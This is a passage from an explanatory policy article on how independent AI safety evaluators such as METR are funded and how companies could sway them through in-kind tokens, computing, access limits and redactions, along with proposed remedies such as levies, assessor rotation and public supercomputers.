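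Bak-Coleman knew about the job talks because METR published them in the same report, so his example is evidence of a weak checklist, not of concealment. He also points out that the standard does not prevent a company's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025, though nothing suggests that Anthropic controls it.

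### Help that a company can withdraw

METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it makes significant use of free tokens, the units labs use to measure and charge for use of their models. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year and also uses free tokens that would otherwise cost $5 million. If the labs withdrew the tokens after a harsh report, the evaluator would have to find $5 million or do less testing. A donor could cover the $5 million, but no donor can buy access to an unreleased model or its training records.

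Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, offers in-kind support that is easier to replace. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) promises up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for retraining models. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a researcher could continue with the same model on rented machines if the credits stopped.

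The suggested topics include how much harm a model could do after release if someone worked hard to remove its safeguards. The company had recently released two open-weight models, so it is inviting research that could count against that decision. But the credits do not pay salaries, and they favour methods that work on Tinker. They would also cover only about an eighth of the $415,000 cost of renting 64 chips for three months.

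NVIDIA's commitment to British research on the safety and security of AI agents is much larger. The pledge, which Manifund dates to October 2026, is for $250 million of computing over five years, a long period for the field. Spread evenly, that would be $50 million a year. However, NVIDIA sells chips to most of the labs, so it would lose money if researchers persuaded governments to limit the size of training runs. A university that hired a team to use the free computing would also be in trouble if NVIDIA stopped supplying it in the third year. A contract with fixed delivery dates would reduce that risk, and a gift of the machines would almost remove it.

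The law has not yet settled what access evaluators should get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A company that wanted to discourage a critical evaluator could therefore offer slightly less access, information and time and still argue that it had complied.

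### Levies and public computing

A levy would address the weakness that ended the AI Safety Fund, because companies could not stop paying. A plan in Tech Policy Press for a pooled assessment fund offers a possible rate, although its payments would be voluntary. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million a year by the plan's estimate. Five companies would together contribute $50 million to $250 million a year, probably enough to fund several evaluators like METR.

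The plan would also rotate assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for auditors of listed companies, and give them a protected way to report interference. Rotation reduces the temptation to please a long-standing client, but it also removes a team just as it has learned how a lab works, which may be a serious loss when few people have the skills.

Payers can keep some influence even when a charge is compulsory, as drug regulation shows. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992, and these now cover most of the cost of reviewing their medicines. The law that authorises the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the regulator and the industry negotiate performance targets, including how quickly the regulator should work.

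A levy tied to capital spending would create another problem. If an evaluator's warning led governments to slow AI development, companies would build fewer data centres and the evaluators' budget would shrink. A fixed charge for each frontier model would have a similar flaw. Governments could avoid this problem by paying evaluators a set sum from general taxation and collecting the levy separately, but politicians could then cut the sum.

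Public computing would also make safety researchers less dependent on the companies that supply it. A supplier that dislikes a finding cannot take back machines a government has already bought. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened in 2025, has more than 5,000 NVIDIA chips. In principle it could run about 80 projects of 64 chips at once, though safety researchers have to share it with the rest of British science. Researchers could use such machines to study open-weight models in any way they liked, but they would still need a lab's permission to examine the internal workings of Claude or GPT.

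### The charge that rules only lend credibility

Some critics think incomplete rules are worse than none because they let a company describe a dependent evaluator as independent. Bak-Coleman asks whether the forum's members have "simply manufactured the appearance of independence". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

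Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors can stay when the company wants them to leave. METR could get that power only from law, not from rules about its donors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Rules about company money also don't address criticism of evaluators' other ties. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, the movement for evidence-based giving that produced many of the field's donors. An evaluator that refused all company money and relied on those donors would satisfy METR's rule but still have the ties these critics object to.

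Rules that reveal a company's interference weaken the credibility objection. Because METR had the right to describe Anthropic's redactions, readers could see that the company had removed most of the best evidence and could lower their confidence in the conclusions. Without that right, METR would have had to publish its conclusions without explaining why so much of the evidence was missing, or publish nothing. But the description helps only people who read the assessment, so a legislator who hears the conclusion in a hearing may never learn what Anthropic removed.
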